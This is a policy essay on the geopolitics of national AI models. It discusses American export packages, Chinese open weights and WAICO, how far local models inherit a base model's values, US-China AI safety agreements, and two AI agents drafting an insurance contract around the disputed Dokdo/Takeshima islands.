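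The Department of Commerce's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out the detailed terms. Companies form a consortium and offer all five layers of an AI system: hardware, data pipelines, models, security and applications. American content should normally make up at least 51 percent of the hardware's value, and Americans should own at least 51 percent of the company behind the model. Nobody from a "country of concern", a category in American defence law that covers China, may join a consortium, even as a local partner.

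To decide which packages to promote, officials consider whether a proposal follows the rules, serves the order's goals, protects national security and meets cybersecurity standards. They don't have to test how the model answers questions. The same government requires political neutrality in the models it buys for its own staff, but neutrality is not one of these criteria. The packages may still carry American values, since the models already have them. The order's wording about governance models also lets officials consider values, but for now the programme selects mainly by ownership.

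Foreign models can be included in a package in two ways. In exceptional cases a foreign company may supply the model, but only for its home country and only if officials decide that this serves America's interest. A Korean company could provide the model in a package for South Korea but not in one for Vietnam. The terms are easier for open-weight models from friendly countries, which qualify if an American company handles the deployment, fine-tuning and support. The Singaporean model SEA-LION could presumably reach Vietnam this way, but an American company would then fine-tune it. In the experiments on immigration, example answers used in fine-tuning changed models' stances the most.

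The department won't accept open-weight models that Chinese companies developed. The clause doesn't mention models that others have adapted from Chinese ones, such as the Japanese versions of Qwen. If officials read it strictly, they could exclude much of the world's local AI.

Companies had sent 78 applications to the AI exports program by July, according to the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that the department named the first 33 consortia in November, including one led by Salesforce. American diplomats will offer the consortia's packages from a "menu", and the consortia can also get faster export reviews and help finding federal finance. However, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the government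 may only be approving deals that companies would have made anyway.

Export controls are a less precise tool. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in the same week, the Commerce Department moved to restrict sales of American AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under an arms embargo, and to require licences for five more countries. The United States and nine partners have also signed Pax Silica, a declaration on secure AI supply chains. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) raises doubts about who will finance the declaration's proposed $250 million fund.

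The United States ties chip supply to alliances, as the argument for blocs requires. But its conditions mostly cover whom partners trade with and where the chips end up. A bloc based on values would also require partners' models to produce answers that favor American positions.

### China's free weights and its new organisation

Chinese companies compete mainly by giving models away. The state-run Global Times article *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) describes Kimi K3 as the world's largest open model, with 2.8 trillion parameters.

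A model that anyone can download may still be expensive to run. If each parameter takes up one byte and each chip has 192 gigabytes of memory, the number of chips needed just to hold Kimi K3 is

$$\frac{2.8\times10^{12}}{192\times10^{9}} \approx 14.6$$

That means at least 15 data-centre chips just to load the model, and many more to serve a country. A government that runs Kimi K3 on American chips depends on China for the next version and on the United States for more hardware. Depending on both is uncomfortable, but it doesn't put the country in either bloc.

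China also has a new international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Russia, Belarus, Cuba, Venezuela, Serbia and Brazil among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran, Georgia and Tanzania, signed by the end of that month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Analysts see WAICO as a body for developing countries outside Western arrangements such as the G7.

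The agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) sets out general principles. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists the purposes of the UN Charter, a "people-centered approach", and AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". Hardly any government would object to these, so they settle very little about which values members' models should have. If WAICO instead asked its members to train their models on Chinese values, that would be the clearest sign of a value bloc so far.

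This could change. When China proposed the organisation, Ma Zhaoxu of the Chinese foreign ministry said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. The ethical guidelines could grow into a common standard for how models answer. But Ma also said any willing government could join, and a more varied membership will find it harder to agree on anything specific. Vietnam disputes China's claims in the South China Sea, so it is unlikely to want models that describe the islands there as Chinese. Brazil and Iran are also unlikely to agree on how a model should respond to a gay teenager.

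Russia, another founder, would struggle to lead a bloc of its own. Kuteynikov and Popovets point out that the Russian models built on Qwen are absent from international leaderboards and well outside the top ten on Russian-language ones. Sberbank trains GigaChat from scratch, but its engineers modelled the architecture on DeepSeek's. This makes Russia dependent on Chinese engineering but does not import Chinese values, because an architecture does not determine a model's political views. Russia's chips are a mix of Chinese ones and Western ones that buyers got before the export controls or smuggled in afterwards. Its planned values benchmark may be easier to export than its models, because a government that wants a test for "traditional values" could copy the method, replace the list of values and apply it to whichever model it already has.

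### Countries that take from both sides

Many countries don't pick a side. *'Sovereign AI' is really about having a choice* (Gordon, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Humain, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, presented an Arabic model built by the Chinese company MiniMax. Saudi Arabia and Japan are both long-standing partners of the United States, and Japanese companies have adapted at least 19 models from Qwen or DeepSeek. Singapore has used base models from Google, Alibaba and Nvidia within one family of models, and the Swiss used an Alibaba model to grade answers against their national charter. Among these cases, only Russia's use of Chinese models matches its government's alliances.

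This counts against the idea that switching is costly, at least for the model itself. A project that keeps its own training text and example answers can reuse most of them on a new base model. Small projects can also be cheap. Gordon writes that Votee AI, a Hong Kong company, trained its Cantonese model for about $250,000. Its founder argues that governments, the most likely customers for sovereign AI, don't need the most powerful models.

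Switching models costs much more when one supplier provides everything. Suppose a health ministry buys an American package with chips, cloud storage, a model, security software and an app for nurses. To change the model, it may have to replace or retest the app, retrain the nurses and renegotiate the cloud contract. This gives the supplier some power over its customer, which a company that only publishes weights doesn't have. The second phase of the American programme, which opened for applications on 30 November, should help a little because it lets companies apply for single deals without offering the full package.

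Most governments seem to want to avoid depending too much on anyone. The World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) reports that over 60 countries have published an AI strategy but only a handful have invested in their own computing power. It recommends that most countries decide layer by layer what to build and what to get from partners. It also describes a smaller group of countries, rich in technology or capital, that use AI to gain influence abroad.

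Governments see foreign models as threats for different reasons. China blocks ChatGPT, and Putin warns that foreign models teach foreign values. This fear of persuasion pushes a country towards models that share its government's views. Elsewhere the worries are more practical. According to Gordon, Europe wants to keep personal data at home, the Middle East and much of Asia want an AI industry, and smaller economies fear a supplier "who can turn it off". The fear of being cut off works against blocs, because the obvious protection is a second supplier, preferably from a rival bloc.

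Better adoption figures would help to test whether local models are forming a patchwork or rival blocs. Download counts, such as the 3 billion for Qwen, are a poor measure of which countries depend on a model, because a student in Jakarta who installs it on ten machines adds ten downloads, while a ministry that serves a million people from one copy adds one. Data on which base model handles most people's questions in each country's schools, clinics and offices would be more useful.

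### Dependence and agreement

Even perfect adoption figures would show only which countries depend on which suppliers, not whether they agree with them. A country *depends* on a supplier if it would lose something important by being cut off. It *agrees* with the supplier if its models take the same positions, for whatever reason. Russia agrees with China about Taiwan and would do so even if Alibaba had never made Qwen, so a Russian model that calls Taiwan Chinese doesn't show that Alibaba's training influenced it.

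SEA-LION's move from Qwen to an Nvidia model offers a way to separate the two. Researchers could put the same political questions to both base models and to the versions of SEA-LION built on them, and calculate how far the local model moved with its supplier:

$$\lambda = \frac{L_{\text{new}}-L_{\text{old}}}{B_{\text{new}}-B_{\text{old}}}$$

Here *L* is the local model's score and *B* is the base model's. Suppose that on a scale of pro-China lean, Qwen scored 0.30 and Nvidia's model 0.05, while SEA-LION went from 0.20 to 0.10. Then λ would be −0.10/−0.25, or 0.4, meaning the local model's score moved two fifths as far as the base model's. If λ were near 1, a local model would share its base model's lean, and a country would change sides on such questions whenever it changed its base model. If λ were near 0, local training would determine the answers.

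The result would be rough, because the Singaporean team also changed its training data between versions. The Japanese companies' work hints at what to expect. After they retrained their Chinese models, about a sixth of the gap in refusals between Chinese and Western models remained. If that is typical, dependence on a foreign model passes on some of its values, but too weakly to hold a bloc together without further pressure.

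Suppliers could apply that pressure on purpose. An American official could make faster export reviews conditional on how a partner's chatbot describes Taiwan, and a Chinese company could offer its best model only to partners that keep its post-training. The American terms include no such condition so far. Open weights are poorly suited to building a value bloc, because a company that has published its weights can't attach political conditions to the copies people already have.

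### The case for uniformity

The models might also stay alike, a possibility that neither argument covers. Similarity best describes their everyday advice today, since it varies so little with the developer's country.

There are good reasons to expect this to continue. National projects build on the same few base models and often train on the same example answers. When they do write principles, they tend to choose ones that nearly everybody accepts. The American programme could add to the effect, because several of the 33 packages it offers buyers may contain the same model. Salesforce's package, for example, runs on other companies' models as well as its own.

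Uniform values would prevent some conflicts, because models in different countries wouldn't contradict each other. But people who disagree with those values would have no alternative. A conservative Muslim who dislikes one model's advice about her daughter would get much the same advice from another country's model. A mistake would also spread further, because every country would make it at once.

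The outcome seems to depend on the subject. Advice about work and family is fairly uniform across models. Descriptions of leaders and borders vary with the developer's country, and blocs are possible on those subjects. A patchwork is most likely in language, manners and local law, since local projects already put most of their effort there and few outsiders would object.

### What governments have agreed with each other

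Patchwork pluralism needs shared rules for conflicts between patches. Governments have reached several agreements on AI in 2026, nearly all of them about safety.

The United States and China set out rival approaches to AI at a United Nations dialogue in July, according to The Next Web. The United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open models as a public good that could reduce inequality between countries. They disagreed about how much to regulate AI and who gets access to it. Resolving that disagreement would not necessarily settle what a model should say about marriage or the status of an island.

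The American and Chinese governments got further on their own. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports that after a September summit in Washington they announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. By mid-November they still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel, what counts as an incident or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If a Chinese chatbot started giving American voters the wrong election date, Washington might treat as an attack what Beijing considered a bug, and it's unclear whether anyone would have to report it.

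Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. These agreements are unlikely to become worldwide rules soon, because at the same summit Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

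The agreement on military decisions rests on the value that people should decide about the use of force. This is a thin value in Walzer's sense, one that very different cultures can share. It governs what armies do with models but places no limit on what a model tells the public.

Safety is easier to agree on than values because both sides lose if someone mistakes a malfunction for an attack. An agreement on values would require each government to give up some control over its own models' answers for little in return. Having no such agreement may be better than two governments deciding together what everyone's models should say. But some conflicts between patches need a rule, and there is still no agreed procedure for resolving them.

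The September agreement contains a useful example, probably by accident, of a disagreement over terms. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government announcing an "AI Dialogue". The White House said that the two leaders had agreed on the American term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Beijing kept its own. The disagreement did no harm because both texts describe the same meetings and the same channel.

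### Two agents and one contract

Companies could use the same method. Suppose a South Korean tour operator runs boats to the disputed islands of Dokdo, or Takeshima, and wants insurance from a Japanese company. Each company leaves the drafting to an AI agent, and the contract has to say where the boats are covered. Suppose also that each country's law forbids the local company's agent to approve a text that calls the islands the other country's territory.

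The agents can work out much of the contract without deciding who owns the islands. The insurer needs to know where the boats go, so the policy can specify the area within 20 kilometres of 37°14′ north, 131°52′ east. The Korean version can call this area Dokdo and the Japanese version Takeshima. Another clause can say that nothing in the contract affects either country's claim.

The trip's legality is a harder problem. Insurance usually excludes illegal trips, and the operator lands with a permit from the Korean authorities, which makes the trip legal in Korea's view but not in Japan's, since Japan holds that Korea has no right to issue permits there. The agents can avoid this dispute too, by requiring a permit from whichever authority actually runs the landing stage. Both companies know which authority that is, and they can accept the requirement without saying that it ought to be in charge.

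In general, the agents can reach an agreement only if

$$A_K \cap A_J \cap C \neq \varnothing$$

*A*ₖ is the set of texts that the Korean agent may approve, *A*ⱼ is the same for the Japanese agent, and *C* is the set of texts clear enough to settle what the companies owe each other. The formula says that at least one text must belong to all three sets. A shared procedure can help the agents to find such a text. It can't create one if the two laws leave none, so the wording of the laws matters a great deal:

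| What both countries' laws require of an agent | Coordinates only | Own name in each language version | One text that mentions both claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never call the islands the other country's territory | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Never approve the other country's name or mention its claim | Allowed | Allowed only if each agent answers for its own version alone | Forbidden |
| State its own country's ownership in any text that covers the islands | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

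The agents can usually find a contract they can both sign when a law forbids certain statements, but usually not when it requires one, because the other side has to approve the same contract. States that want their companies to trade across a disputed border should therefore write narrow prohibitions rather than required statements.

A simple procedure could work. Before drafting, each agent would disclose the rules it has to follow and which authority made them. The agents would then mark every clause that depends on who owns the islands, try to rewrite these clauses in terms of coordinates or actual control, and send any they can't rewrite to people at both companies. Companies could start using this procedure now, without a treaty.

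It would still leave some matters open. If Korea and Japan both tax the premium as domestic business, the companies can agree on who bears the cost, but they can't decide which country is entitled to the tax. They can take a dispute over payment for a sunken boat to a private arbitrator, but a national court can refuse to enforce the arbitrator's decision if it violates that country's public policy. Agents can disclose only the rules their developers know about. If the Korean agent's base model learned from its training text to prefer one name, the agent could use that name in an annex without breaking any disclosed rule. Searching the final text for both names would catch this, but not a subtler slant in how the contract describes the area.

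The two governments could make this safer by approving a standard wording in advance, so that no company risked prosecution for using it. Each would then have to let its companies sign contracts that don't assert its claim. A government could accept that if it only wants to stop its models from conceding the islands, but not if it wants every mention of the islands to repeat its claim.
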